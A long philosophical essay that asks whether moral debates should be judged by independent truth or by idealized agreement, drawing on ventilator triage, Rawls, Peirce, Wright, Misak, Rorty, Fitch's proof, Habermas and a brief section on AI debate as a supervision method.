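# Truth or ideal agreement: by what standard should a debate about morality be judged?

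## What it means to judge a debate by truth or by agreement

A debate can be judged by whether it reached the truth, which does not depend on what the debaters think, or by whether it reached a result that everyone concerned would accept after hearing all the arguments, with nobody deceived, silenced or threatened. The choice between these standards makes little practical difference on most factual questions, but it matters a good deal on moral ones, because some philosophers deny that there is any moral truth beyond what people would accept under those conditions. The dispute runs from the American pragmatists of the nineteenth century through German moral philosophy of the twentieth. It has recently become a technical question too, because AI researchers now have AI systems argue against each other before a judge and need to know what would count as a correct verdict.

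A hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who will die without it. One came first, but the other is more likely to survive with it. Doctors, relatives and an ethics committee debate who should get it and reach a decision. What would make that decision correct?

Official bodies have given different answers. In *Systemising triage*, Meier (2022) compared thirteen sets of national guidelines for rationing intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Only the British Medical Association and the Spanish Ministry of Health actively endorsed first come, first served, although the Spanish ministry also warned in the same document that the rule might favour patients with poor prospects. The Canadian, Pakistani and Swiss guidelines rejected it. The Austrian, German and Swiss bodies gave most weight to a patient's predicted chance of leaving intensive care alive, while the Swedish council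 gave priority to the sickest, which usually saves fewer lives.

The argument for giving a ventilator to the patient more likely to survive is that it saves nobody if the person who gets it dies anyway. Defenders of a queue point out that it is simple to run, that hospitals use it in normal times, and that no doctor has to weigh one patient's prospects against another's. But as Meier notes, arrival time depends on where people live and how easily they can travel, so a queue is a poor substitute for a lottery. According to *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, New York State's guidelines rejected first come, first served even for breaking ties between patients with equal prospects, because it penalizes disadvantaged people, and used a random draw for those ties among adults.

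Some of this disagreement is about facts. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation built from the records of 2,365 patients whom a New York City health system put on ventilators in the spring of 2020. It compares eight allocation strategies, including a lottery and first come, first served, to find which would keep the most patients alive. The paper leaves the survival results for a separate publication. Even if they clearly show that another strategy would save the most lives, a defender of first come, first served could accept every number and still hold that the hospital was wrong to override the earlier arrival's claim, and more data would not settle that part of the dispute.

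### The standard and the procedure

Every debate has a procedure, which sets who may speak, what they may say, who decides and when the debate ends. It also has a standard, which is whatever makes its result correct. People easily confuse the two because a well-run debate gives them confidence in its result. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the American political philosopher John Rawls described three ways a procedure can relate to the justice of its outcome, and his examples help distinguish procedure from standard.

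Suppose several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. They let one man cut, on condition that he takes the last piece. He wants as much cake as he can get, so he cuts it evenly, assuming he is able to. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because the criterion for the right outcome can be stated before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to meet it. He thought such cases rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

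A criminal trial also has a criterion that comes before the procedure: the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. This is called imperfect procedural justice because no rules of evidence can guarantee that result. A court may follow every rule and still, through nobody's fault, send an innocent man to prison.

Now suppose some people make a series of fair bets. They bet voluntarily, nobody cheats, and no bet favours either side. However the money ends up distributed, the result is fair, and there was no earlier fact about who ought to have it. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice, where the outcome is fair because the procedure is. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, gives the example of a lottery, which different people could win fairly.

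If the hospital drew lots for the ventilator, and the winner had a right to it simply because the draw was fair, that would be pure procedural justice. A hospital that wants to save whoever is more likely to live has a criterion in advance and, like a court, may misapply it. Problems roughly like this fall under what Rawls calls allocative justice, which concerns how to divide a given stock of goods among particular people with known needs and no prior claims on the goods. He remarks that in such cases it is natural to go by need, or even to maximize the total benefit. Someone who defends the queue would object that having come first is a prior claim.

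Both standards make the debate about the ventilator more like a trial than a bet, because both set a right answer that doesn't depend on what the committee actually decides. Hardly anyone would deny that the committee could keep to its rules and still be wrong. If the right answer is an independent truth, one that holds whether or not anyone, however well placed, would agree to it, the committee can obviously miss it. The committee can also be wrong if the right answer is whatever everyone would accept after full and fair argument, because it had forty minutes, both patients were unconscious and the senior consultant did most of the talking.

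The two views differ over what the committee can be right or wrong about. On the second view, it can be right or wrong only about what people would accept. This makes the second view resemble the fair bet, so Rawls's insistence that a pure procedure "must actually be carried out" is a problem for it. Almost any distribution of money could have come about through fair gambling, so the fact that a distribution could have come about that way does nothing to justify it. Yet nobody carries out the full and fair argument about the ventilator. To avoid Rawls's objection, a defender of the second view has to claim that such an argument *would* end in one particular answer. If equally careful people might settle on the queue in one run of the argument and on survival in another, the standard picks out no answer.

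### Truth, justification and tests for truth

Triage teams commonly rank patients by the SOFA score, which, as Walsh and colleagues explain, adds up dysfunction in six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. Suppose one patient has good scores and the other has bad ones, so the doctors believe the first will live. They give her the ventilator and she dies. Their belief was justified but false. Justification depends on the evidence someone has at a given time, so a belief can gain or lose it as the evidence changes. Whether the patient would live did not depend on what the doctors knew.

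It is much less clear that a moral claim can fail in the same way. The claim "the patient more likely to survive should get the ventilator" might have the best arguments behind it tonight and lose that support next week, when somebody thinks of a better objection. Both sides of the dispute can accept this. They disagree about whether the claim could still be false if there were no better objection to find, however long people argued. Those who believe in independent moral truth say it could, while those who define moral correctness by what people would accept see nothing that "false" could still mean in that case.

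A related mistake is to confuse a definition of truth with a test for it. Chemists can rely on litmus paper to detect acid, but turning the paper red is not what makes something an acid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), the pragmatist William James seems to claim that being verified makes an idea true just as having a lot of money makes a person wealthy. Verification would then be what truth consists in, rather than only a test for it. The article also criticizes James for blurring an account of true ideas, and of why people value them, with an account of what the concept of truth is.

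Agreement can be evidence that an answer is right, or it can be what makes the answer right. Two members of the hospital's committee might both say that the right answer is the one everybody would accept after full argument, but mean different things by it. One thinks the queue is just or unjust regardless of what people agree on, and that careful people who hear every side are likely to notice which. Her colleague thinks the justice of a rule consists in its being acceptable to everybody.

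They also have to explain different things. She has to say why agreement should track moral truth, and admit that it might sometimes fail to. He does not have to do either, but he has to say which conditions of argument count as good ones. He cannot justify his choice by saying that those conditions lead people to the truth, because on his account there is no separate truth for them to lead to.

### Actual and idealized agreement

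Actual agreement is still not a serious candidate for the standard. Slavery was widely accepted in the ancient Mediterranean world and in many later societies. Aristotle defended it in the *Politics* by arguing that some people are slaves by nature. If actual agreement made moral claims correct, slavery would have been permissible wherever enough people accepted it, and the first person there to condemn it would have been mistaken. Every moral reformer would be wrong until a majority agreed. A government could make a moral claim true by frightening or tricking its subjects into agreeing with it.

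Believers in independent truth and defenders of agreement can both condemn the old consensus on slavery. Believers in independent truth hold that slavery was wrong all along and that most people failed to see it. Defenders of agreement can point out that enslaved people had no say in the consensus, and that those who did had much to gain from slavery. The example therefore rules out actual agreement as the standard, but it doesn't decide between truth and ideal agreement.

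The better sort of agreement is idealized agreement, which people would reach under specified better conditions of argument. These might include more information, unlimited time, the absence of threats, and a voice for everyone the decision affects. Each condition makes the standard more plausible but also moves it further from anything a person could observe. A hospital that can count its committee's votes still can't observe how the committee would vote if it had unlimited time and included both patients in good health.

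Ethicists writing about ventilators often appeal to agreement. Issues in Science and Technology's *Who Should Get the Last Ventilator?* reported general agreement that the goal should be to save the greatest number of lives, which is a claim about what people actually think. Wasserman, Persad and Millum (2020), in *Setting priorities fairly in response to Covid-19*, went further. They listed points on which they believed reasonable people should not differ, "even if they do", including the relevance of saving lives and the flaws of first come, first served. Their claim is about what people ought to accept, so the British and Spanish endorsements of first come, first served are not counterexamples to it. The claim leaves open whether reasonable people should reject first come, first served because it is unjust, or whether its being unjust just means that reasonable people would reject it.

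### Three positions

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician and scientist who founded pragmatism, held that a true opinion is one that would stand up to inquiry however far people pursued it. The end of inquiry is the imagined point at which further investigation would no longer change anyone's opinion. For Peirce, an opinion can be true even if nobody ever reaches that point. On his account, the correct answer about the ventilator is the one that would survive all further experience and argument.

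The German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel developed a discourse theory. They use "discourse" to mean argument in which people set action aside to test a disputed claim by reasons alone. On this view, a moral norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in such an argument. The hospital's rule would then have to be acceptable to the patients who lose by it as well as to those who gain.

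Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true and that no agreement, actual or ideal, makes them true. If the patient more likely to survive ought to have the ventilator, then she ought to have it even if a perfectly fair and well-informed discussion would end in agreement to give it to whoever came first. A realist may still value discussion highly, as the best test people have of whether a moral claim is true.

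### Debate between AI systems

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to check alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. In their version, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides who won. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to raise its own chance of winning. Their central hope was that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, in which case an honest debater could win even when the judge knows far less than either side. Researchers have since varied the format. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 write their statements simultaneously over three turns, and used both humans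 and weaker AI models as judges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it.

That description is almost entirely about procedure. Irving and colleagues did suggest telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing", which makes truth the intended standard. But the reward goes to whichever debater the judge picks, and the verdict shows only that one person actually agrees. Experimenters can measure how often verdicts differ from the truth when they already know the answer. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments, one true and one false in each pair, so they could count how often judges chose wrongly. Nobody has a known answer against which to check a verdict about the ventilator. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) examines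 questions where neither the judge nor the debaters have a known answer to go by, and the researchers could not compute the judge's accuracy on them.

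## Truth as what would survive inquiry

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce described how astronomers and physicists had measured the speed of light. Some timed the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, some studied small apparent shifts in the positions of stars, and others used apparatus on the ground. Their results differed at first but drew together as each group improved its method, although nobody had the true figure to compare them with. Peirce thought this convergence helped show what people mean when they call an opinion true.

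Peirce was applying what philosophers now call the pragmatic maxim, a rule that we find out what a concept means by working out what practical effects its object could conceivably have. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, sets out his three grades of clarity. Someone has the first grade of clarity about hardness if they can pick out hard things, the second if they can 'define' it, as in "hardness is the ability to resist pressure", and the third if they know what to expect of hard things, for instance that lunch will not fall through a hard table. Saying that a true belief corresponds to reality gives a definition, which is the second grade. Peirce accepted this definition but thought it useless, since nobody can inspect the reality separately from the belief. The third grade of clarity about truth is knowing to expect that further inquiry will not overturn a true belief.

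### From fate to an ideal limit

In 1878 Peirce put this as a claim about the future, writing that the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He explained in a footnote that by fate he meant only something sure to come about, not anything superstitious. This wording makes an opinion's truth depend on unrelated events. One stubborn investigator could prevent agreement forever, or an epidemic could kill everyone working on the question. Bertrand Russell objected that the last man on earth would be too busy keeping warm and fed to have wiser opinions than ours.

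Peirce saw part of the difficulty. He conceded in the same essay that human perversity might delay agreement indefinitely, or even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts. But he denied that this would make the proposition true. He thought that if another species investigated the question properly after our extinction, it would reach the opinion we had missed.

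In 1878 Peirce imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it. He said then that whether to call it hard was only a matter of how we choose to speak, since nothing ever tested it. In *Issues of Pragmaticism* (1905) he took that back and said the diamond was hard, because it would have resisted scratching if somebody had tried. If truth also concerns what *would* happen, it needs neither an actual consensus nor an actual end to research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce's later formulations refer less to fate and unanimity. By 1901 he was defining truth by "the ideal limit towards which endless investigation would tend to bring scientific belief".

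"Limit" is used here in its mathematical sense. The numbers 3, 3.1, 3.14 and 3.141 approach π, and adding decimals brings them as close to it as anyone likes. The series never ends or reaches π, but π is still a definite number. Peirce made this comparison himself, and hoped that the errors of science would shrink as the error of 3.14159 does when the calculation continues. As Legg stresses, the "end" of inquiry is therefore its aim, not a date when researchers run out of work. Peirce could hold that each question would eventually be answered without holding that there would be a time when all of them had been, just as every whole number has a larger one though no whole number is larger than all the others.

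That point answers Mark Johnston, who supposed that the limit of inquiry must be a single ideal theory from which every truth follows. Peirce never needed such a theory. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules it out, because any consistent theory with a usable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved.

W. V. O. Quine raises a harder objection, that one number can be nearer to π than another but nobody has defined a distance between theories. Legg replies that scientists do compare theories in a rougher way. If two theories differ only by one extra hypothesis, and that hypothesis correctly predicts something new, the theory that includes it seems nearer the truth. Some astronomers adopted Copernicus's system because its successes were so striking, even though it implied that Mercury and Venus should change noticeably in size over the year, which nobody at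 the time could see. This answer is reasonable for astronomy but helps less with a rule for allocating ventilators, because such a rule doesn't predict anything.

### Warrant that lasts

Pragmatic theories of truth had few defenders by the middle of the twentieth century. Hilary Putnam revived a theory close to Peirce's in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He used John Dewey's phrase "warranted assertibility" for having good enough grounds to assert a claim, and proposed that a true claim is one people would have such grounds to assert under ideal conditions. Truth is then "independent of justification here and now, but not independent of all justification". The doctors who believed that their patient would live were justified, but Putnam could still call their belief false because people in a better position to judge would not have shared it.

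Putnam intended the ideal conditions to vary from claim to claim, and not to require that all science be complete. He later explained that for the claim that there is a chair in his study, they would mean being in the study, in good light, with working eyes and a clear head.

Crispin Wright managed without the word "ideal". In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) he called a claim superassertible if some state of information gives it a warrant that would survive however much anyone added to that information. Let *s* and *t* stand for states of information that investigation could reach, let *t* ≥ *s* mean that *t* contains everything in *s* and possibly more, and let W(*p*, *t*) mean that *t* gives warrant for the claim *p*. Then:

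S(*p*) ↔ ∃*s* ∀*t* (*t* ≥ *s* → W(*p*, *t*))

This means that the claim is warranted in some state of information and remains warranted however that state is extended. Suppose the hospital committee wants to know whether patient A arrived before patient B.

| State | What the committee has | Is there warrant for "A came first"? |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | Desk logs give 9:10 for A and 9:40 for B | Yes |
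| *s*₁ | *s*₀, and a report that the clock at B's entrance ran an hour fast | No |
| *s*₂ | *s*₁, and a repair record: a technician had corrected the clock that afternoon | Yes |
| *s*₃ | *s*₂, and a satellite log that puts B's ambulance at the door at 9:38 | Yes |
| *s*₄ | *s*₂, and camera footage of A walking in at 9:09 | Yes |

The tree branches after *s*₂, depending on whether the committee finds the satellite log or the footage next. If no further discovery on either branch would remove the warrant, then *s*₂ is the state the formula requires, and the claim is superassertible. The opening state *s*₀ does not qualify, because *s*₁ extends it and the warrant fails there.

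The committee could not tell the difference from within the inquiry. At *s*₀ the logs looked perfectly good, and at *s*₂ the members could not check every discovery that anybody might ever make. The order of the quantifiers also matters. If the formula required only that every state have *some* extension in which the claim has warrant (∀*s* ∃*t*), a claim that kept gaining and losing warrant forever would pass.

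The formula alone doesn't stop a claim and its negation from both being superassertible, each on its own branch of the tree. To rule that out, any two states of information must have a common extension, so that people on different branches can pool what they know and one side can lose its warrant. People can easily pool evidence about arrival times, but it is much less obvious whether two moral traditions could pool their reasons in this way.

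Wright offered superassertibility as an account of truth only for subjects, such as what is funny, where every truth is one we could recognize. He also claimed that it expresses what pragmatists want from truth as well as any other candidate does, though he declined to call himself a pragmatist.

Cheryl Misak does accept the label. In *Truth, Politics, Morality*, Misak (2000) holds that a true belief is one that inquiry could not improve upon and that experience and argument would not defeat. She writes that true beliefs "would withstand doubt, were we to inquire as far as we fruitfully could". With the word "fruitfully", Misak avoids requiring infinite inquiry, since a question about arrival times may be exhausted in an afternoon. Elsewhere she conceded to Quine that inquiry need not steadily approach a limit. She granted that it can go badly wrong for generations, and held that Peirce needed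 only that it produce consensus.

Misak calls this an "elucidation" of truth rather than a definition, and the difference affects what standard a debate should meet. Someone who believes in independent truth can agree that true beliefs survive inquiry, and will say that they survive because they are true. The disagreement starts with the further claim that being true is nothing more than surviving inquiry. The summary of Misak's position in *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* includes that claim, since it denies that truth could transcend our investigative practices in the long run. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) traces the ambiguity to Peirce. He wrote in 1878 that the practical effects of a thing are the whole of our conception of it, but elsewhere he merely advised looking to the upshot of our concepts.

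Peirce's remarks about reality also lend support to both truth and ideal agreement as the standard. He said that science seeks to fit belief to real things whose characters do not depend on our opinions. But he also said that reality is independent of what any finite number of people think, though not necessarily of thought in general. The second remark makes his standard look like idealized agreement among an unlimited community of investigators, and Habermas took up this part of his view.

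### Agreement without the ideal

In 1979, Richard Rorty tied truth to actual rather than ideal agreement, describing it as whatever our peers, other things being equal, will "let us get away with saying". He later admitted that the phrase was provocative, and that he had tended to swing between reducing truth to justification and holding that there is very little to say about truth.

Rorty argued that an audience whose approval would guarantee truth can no more exist than a largest integer can, because any audience might be followed by one that knows more. Everybody could accept a belief for a million years and drop it the year after, so an inquirer could never tell whether she had reached the truth or only a belief that had satisfied everyone so far. He concluded that truth is not a goal of inquiry and that people should aim to justify their beliefs to one another.

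Legg answers by comparing inquiry to calculus, where an endless process of adding up thinner and thinner rectangles gives a definite area. The comparison shows that an endless process can have a definite result, but not that inquiry has one. Some endless series swing back and forth without approaching any value, and opinion on a given question might do the same.

Rorty's account of truth has trouble with the moral reformer whose peers will not let her get away with saying that slavery is wrong. He allowed that people use "true" to caution each other, by saying that a view is justified but might not be true. The reformer could say this of her peers' view and mean that some better audience would take her side. But then Rorty needs to say what makes an audience better. If an audience is better only because it resembles us, a slaveholder can call an audience of slaveholders better for the same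 reason.

The Australian philosopher Huw Price objected to Rorty from within pragmatism. Two members of the committee might disagree about first come, first served, each sincerely and with good grounds given what she has read and seen. If people could fault each other only for insincerity or for lacking grounds of their own, neither could fault the other, and they could leave it there, as they might if one liked tea and the other coffee. But each thinks the other is mistaken, so they argue. Price says that truth supplies a "convenient friction" that makes people engage with each other's opinions, and that without it they would not argue over their differences.

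Price's account explains well why people who argue need the concept of truth. It leaves open whether there is a truth to be found in a particular dispute, and Price grants that his view can look like a kind of fictionalism, according to which truth is a useful pretence. The committee members may need to argue as if there were a right answer about the queue even if there isn't one.

### Facts that nobody can recover

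If truth is what inquiry would settle on, there seems to be no truth about questions that inquiry wouldn't settle, which is absurd because some of them clearly have answers. J. J. C. Smart's example against Peirce was whether Winston Churchill sneezed exactly twice more than Franklin Roosevelt on a particular day in 1941. He either did or he didn't, but nobody counted, the witnesses are dead, and it is hard to imagine what research would settle the matter now. Mark Johnston asked how many cakes were on a tray at a party years ago, and Hartry Field asked how many dinosaurs ever lived.

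Peirce's favourite reply was that people are bad at predicting what they will never know. The French philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something science could not discover. According to Peirce, the spectroscope, which made that discovery possible, was invented almost immediately afterwards. Declaring a question unanswerable is worse than foolishly hoping to answer it, because it discourages people from trying.

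This is good advice for a researcher, but I doubt it rescues the theory of truth.

Comte's stars were still shining, so the evidence kept arriving until someone built an instrument to read it, but a sneeze in 1941 may have left no trace. The objection also doesn't depend on any particular example. It may be reasonable to hope that someone will recover any given lost fact, yet unreasonable to believe that people could recover them all.

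Another reply appeals to an inquiry that could have taken place at the time. On this view, it is true that there were eleven cakes on the tray because somebody who had counted them then would have got eleven. But the natural explanation is that she would have got eleven because there were eleven cakes. A pragmatist who offers only an elucidation of truth can accept this explanation, but one who holds that truth consists in surviving inquiry cannot.

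Late in life Peirce retreated to a more modest position. In a 1908 letter he said that by truth he meant only the belief a person would reach by carrying inquiry far enough, and that he did not claim it was infallibly true that any such belief exists. On this reading, convergence is something people hope for whenever they seriously investigate a question. Peirce then does not have to prove that every question has an answer, but he still has to say that a question has no true answer if inquiry into it would not converge.

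Johnston went further and imagined "Enigmas", things that we could not detect even in principle. Peirce's maxim implies that talk of them is meaningless, because they would have no effects that anyone could experience. This reply will persuade only those who already accept the maxim as a test of meaning.

### Fitch's proof

If truth is what would survive inquiry, then it seems that people could come to know any truth through inquiry. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that this plausible principle has the absurd consequence that every truth is in fact known. He credited the idea to an anonymous referee, whom historians have since identified as Alonzo Church.

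K*p* means "somebody, at some time, knows that *p*", and ◇ means "it is possible that". The proof assumes that anyone who knows "*p* and *q*" knows each part, and that nobody can know something false. Let *p* be the claim that there were eleven cakes on the tray.

1. Suppose that *p* is true and nobody ever knows it: *p* ∧ ¬K*p*.
2. If every truth is knowable, then someone could know this truth too: ◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*).
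3. Imagine that someone does know it. She then knows the first part, so K*p*.
4. She also knows the second part, that nobody ever knows *p*. Since nobody can know something false, ¬K*p*.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so it is impossible for anyone to know that *p* is true and nobody ever knows it: ¬◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*).
6. Step 5 contradicts step 2. If every truth is knowable, the supposition in step 1 must therefore be false, whatever claim we put for *p*. So if *p* is true, somebody at some time knows it: *p* → K*p*.

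Nobody believes that conclusion. People will never find out most of the facts about cakes.

The proof is valid in ordinary logic, so a defender of the principle has to change the logic or weaken the principle. Intuitionist logic does not permit the last step, from "it is not the case that *p* is true and nobody ever knows it" to "if *p* is true, somebody knows it". But an intuitionist who accepts the rest still can't say that there is a truth nobody will ever know, which is almost as strange. Neil Tennant restricted the principle to claims that a person could know without contradiction. Critics find this too convenient, because it exempts exactly the claims that cause the trouble. Dorothy Edgington proposed that when something is actually true, people in some possible situation could know that it is true *in the actual one*. They might know that in our world there were eleven cakes and nobody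 here ever knew it. It is hard to explain how people in a merely possible situation could think about ours in particular.

Fitch's proof refutes the unrestricted claim that every truth is knowable, but it is a much weaker objection to the idea that inquiry could settle how many cakes there were. The unknowable truth combines a claim about the number of cakes with the claim that nobody knows that number, and finding out the number makes the second claim false.

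### When inquiry changes the answer

Robert Shope called a more general form of this mistake the "conditional fallacy". A philosopher commits it when they explain a claim by what would happen if certain conditions held, but overlook that bringing about those conditions could change whether the claim is true.

If truth is what people would accept under ideal conditions, anyone can prove by reasoning alone that somebody at some time inquires under ideal conditions. A definition of truth should not allow this. The claim that nobody ever inquires under ideal conditions is probably true. But people who did so would notice that they were doing it and reject the claim, so the definition makes the claim false. Alvin Plantinga used an argument of this kind in 1982 against accounts like Putnam's.

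The same problem arises for moral claims in more ordinary cases. Suppose the hospital committee has no kidney specialist and ought to consult one before it decides. A committee with ideal information would already have the specialist's advice and would not need to ask. If the right answer is whatever the ideal committee would accept about its own situation, the real committee has no duty to consult anyone.

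The obvious repair is to have the well-informed people advise on the real situation instead of judging their own. They would surely tell the ignorant committee to call a specialist, so the repair seems to work for the hospital. But for the claim about ideal inquirers, it requires people in one possible situation to judge another, which brings back Edgington's difficulty. Wright's version does not entirely avoid trouble either. "Nobody will ever open this drawer" may be true, but investigators who checked the drawer would make it false. Measuring the speed of light, by contrast, does not change it.

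By the mid-1990s Putnam had given up his own account, partly because he could not explain who would decide that the conditions were ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dilemma. Comparing the inquirers' situation with the facts would require a standpoint outside every human theory, the "God's Eye" view that Putnam had introduced his account to avoid. But if people judged by the theory they already hold, their present beliefs would determine which conditions count as ideal, and those conditions would then be used to justify the same beliefs.

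Putnam moved to what he called natural realism, the view that people perceive external things and that true empirical statements correspond to actual states of affairs. He did not extend this to every kind of statement. He thought each kind has its own sort of correctness, so a moral claim could be true without corresponding to anything in the way that a claim about a chair does. The lost cakes and sneezes could therefore count against an account of truth in history without settling whether a similar account is right for morality.

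### Moral reasons and moral experience

Misak's case for moral truth starts from what it is to believe something. A person who believes that the queue is unfair, and isn't just repeating a slogan, commits to giving reasons and to reconsidering if those reasons turn out to be bad. Moral beliefs, she writes, "must be in principle responsive to evidence and argument". *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* concludes that truth has a place in politics, because people have political beliefs and anyone with beliefs aims at truth.

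Misak tests the argument on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi Party and held that a democracy needs a homogeneous people and may have to eliminate those who do not fit. She argues that if Schmitt believes this, he is committed to the belief holding up against experience, including the experience of the people he wants to eliminate. By refusing to hear them, he protects his belief from evidence. Peirce called this the method of tenacity and contrasted it with science. The same charge applies to a slaveholder who never asks enslaved people about slavery.

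Schmitt could answer that he is interested only in winning, not in truth. Misak's argument can't make him care about truth, though it does mean he can't claim to be right. A more awkward reply for Misak is that Schmitt could listen closely to his enemies as a source of information and still give them no say in the decision. The need for evidence is a reason to hear people, but a further argument is needed to show that their refusal should count against a rule.

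Misak's account also requires moral experience that can count for or against moral beliefs. Peirce used "experience" broadly, for whatever forces itself on a person. A mathematician can have it when a diagram does not come out as she expected. Moral experience in this sense might include the shock of seeing a rule applied, being unable to keep defending a principle after hearing a counterexample, or what somebody learns from living under a rule. Suppose a committee member has always favoured ranking patients by their chance of survival. She explains the ranking to the daughter of a man who loses his place because of a long-standing disability, and finds that she can no longer call it fair.

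The committee member's reaction might be evidence against the ranking, or she might simply feel sorry for the person in front of her and forget the patient the ranking would save. Gilbert Harman raised a more general doubt in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber explains it by a particle that passed through. To explain why someone sees an act as wrong, we seem to need only facts about her upbringing and psychology, not a fact about wrongness. A pragmatist can reply that scientific observations also mislead people, and that the remedy in both cases is to gather more observations, so the committee member should also talk to the other patient's family. That helps correct for sympathy with whoever is present, but it doesn't answer Harman, because people with similar upbringings might all react wrongly in the same way.

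Lost evidence is less of a problem for moral inquiry than for history, because the reasons for and against a moral principle do not disappear over time. Once the cakes on a tray have been eaten, the evidence of how many there were is gone. But whenever ventilators run short, people can ask again whether a hospital may treat a patient with better prospects before one who arrived earlier. They can also consider the question using an invented case, to which they can add any facts that matter.

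Fitch's compound truths also look less threatening here. "This practice was wrong, and nobody ever realized it" may be true even though nobody could know both halves. But the second half is a historical claim about what people realized. A pragmatist can limit the claim about what would survive inquiry to purely moral truths, and has a reason to do so other than avoiding Fitch's problem.

Verdicts on particular people are different because they may depend on historical facts that inquiry cannot recover. Whether a doctor who disconnected a patient in 1950 deserves blame may depend on what she knew that night, and if she left no notes, that fact could be lost. Inquiry might still establish that she acted wrongly *if* she knew the patient could recover, but not whether she knew it.

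All this assumes that argument about moral principles would eventually settle, which the survival of the evidence doesn't guarantee. It also lets someone insist that a moral principle might be true even if no argument or experience would ever support it, however far people pursued them. Wright's treatment of comedy makes the corresponding claim about jokes look silly, because a joke that nobody could ever come to find funny isn't funny. Cruelty is a harder case, because many people think it would still be wrong even if every inquirer, however careful, came to approve of it.

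## Habermas's rules for undistorted argument and his consensus theory of truth

Peirce's investigators all want to find the truth, and he said little about what would happen if some of them lied to the others or shut them out. In the early 1970s, Jürgen Habermas proposed that a statement is true if everyone would agree to it for good reasons. He therefore had to address this gap by describing a discussion in which people could win agreement only by giving good reasons.

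Habermas knew that a society can agree and still be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* reports that he described his family as having passively adapted to the Nazi regime. He learned of its crimes after the war, from radio broadcasts of the Nuremberg trials and films about the concentration camps.

### What a speaker claims

Habermas starts from ordinary speech. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he imagines a professor who asks a student in her seminar to bring her a glass of water. The student could refuse by saying that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the seminar ends, that he isn't her employee, or that she only wants to make him look foolish in front of the others.

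Each refusal rejects something the professor implicitly claimed, which Habermas calls a validity claim. She claimed truth for what she took for granted in asking (that water was within reach), rightness for the request (that she was entitled to make it), and truthfulness for herself (that she wanted what she appeared to want). Habermas thinks that anyone who speaks in order to reach an understanding makes all three claims at once, although usually only one is explicit.

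At first he also counted intelligibility as a validity claim, as Barbara Fultner explains in her translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), an English edition of lectures he gave at Princeton in 1971. The shorter list of three claims is also hard to defend. Finlayson and Rees, in *Jürgen Habermas*, the current entry on him in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trace it to Karl Bühler, who held that language expresses a speaker's state, appeals to a hearer and represents the world. They think Habermas's argument for exactly three claims begs the question, and cite Andreas Dorschel's point that a hearer may reject an utterance for its volume or style. But a longer list would not undermine a theory of truth, which needs only the claim to truth and some way of testing it.

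Most of the time nobody challenges these claims. But suppose a nurse tells the hospital's committee that patient A arrived before patient B, and B's sister says the clock at the desk was wrong. According to Maeve Cooke's introduction to Habermas's *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (1998), people can then break off the conversation, try to get their way by other means, as the nurse would by having the sister removed, or examine the disputed claim. Habermas calls this last option moving into discourse. The committee stops relying on the arrival time and, for as long as both patients can wait, treats it as a hypothesis to accept or reject on the strength of the reasons.

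People can test a claim to rightness, such as the claim that hospitals should respect the order of arrival, in the same way. But they can't test a claim to truthfulness by argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, an older entry that Finlayson and Rees's replaced, gives the example of a son who says he cares deeply about his parents but never pays them any attention. His parents have to judge from his actions whether he means it.

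### Communicative and strategic action

A nurse who has the sister removed gets her way without convincing anyone. Habermas calls this strategic action, in which people pursue their own goals by influencing what others do, for instance with a threat, a reward or a trick. In communicative action, people coordinate their behaviour by freely agreeing that there is good reason for it. A consultant who offers a colleague a better shift in return for her vote is acting strategically. He is acting communicatively if he shows her survival figures because he thinks they ought to persuade her, and would change his own mind if she found a mistake in them.

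A transcript of the meeting might not show the difference. The consultant could see his colleague only as an obstacle and read out the same accurate figures because she would find them the hardest to answer.

Habermas holds that communicative action is basic and that strategic uses of language depend on it. A liar, for example, succeeds only if the hearer takes him to be making an honest claim. Habermas writes, "Reaching understanding is the inherent telos [built-in purpose] of human speech." He needs this thesis to show that people already accept the conditions of fair argument by talking to each other. Otherwise, someone who uses language strategically could simply reject those conditions.

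Habermas's point about lying proves less than he wants. A liar does depend on his hearer's trust, but people might trust each other simply because honesty is usually in the speaker's interest. Finlayson and Rees report that most commentators think Habermas failed to establish the thesis, and they note that he redefined the technical terms of his argument so that they almost presupposed its conclusion. Many critics also reject his assumption that strategic actors are selfish. A doctor who manipulates the committee to save a stranger is acting strategically but not selfishly. Joseph Heath has tried to support Habermas with a different argument, that strategic reasoning cannot account for language.

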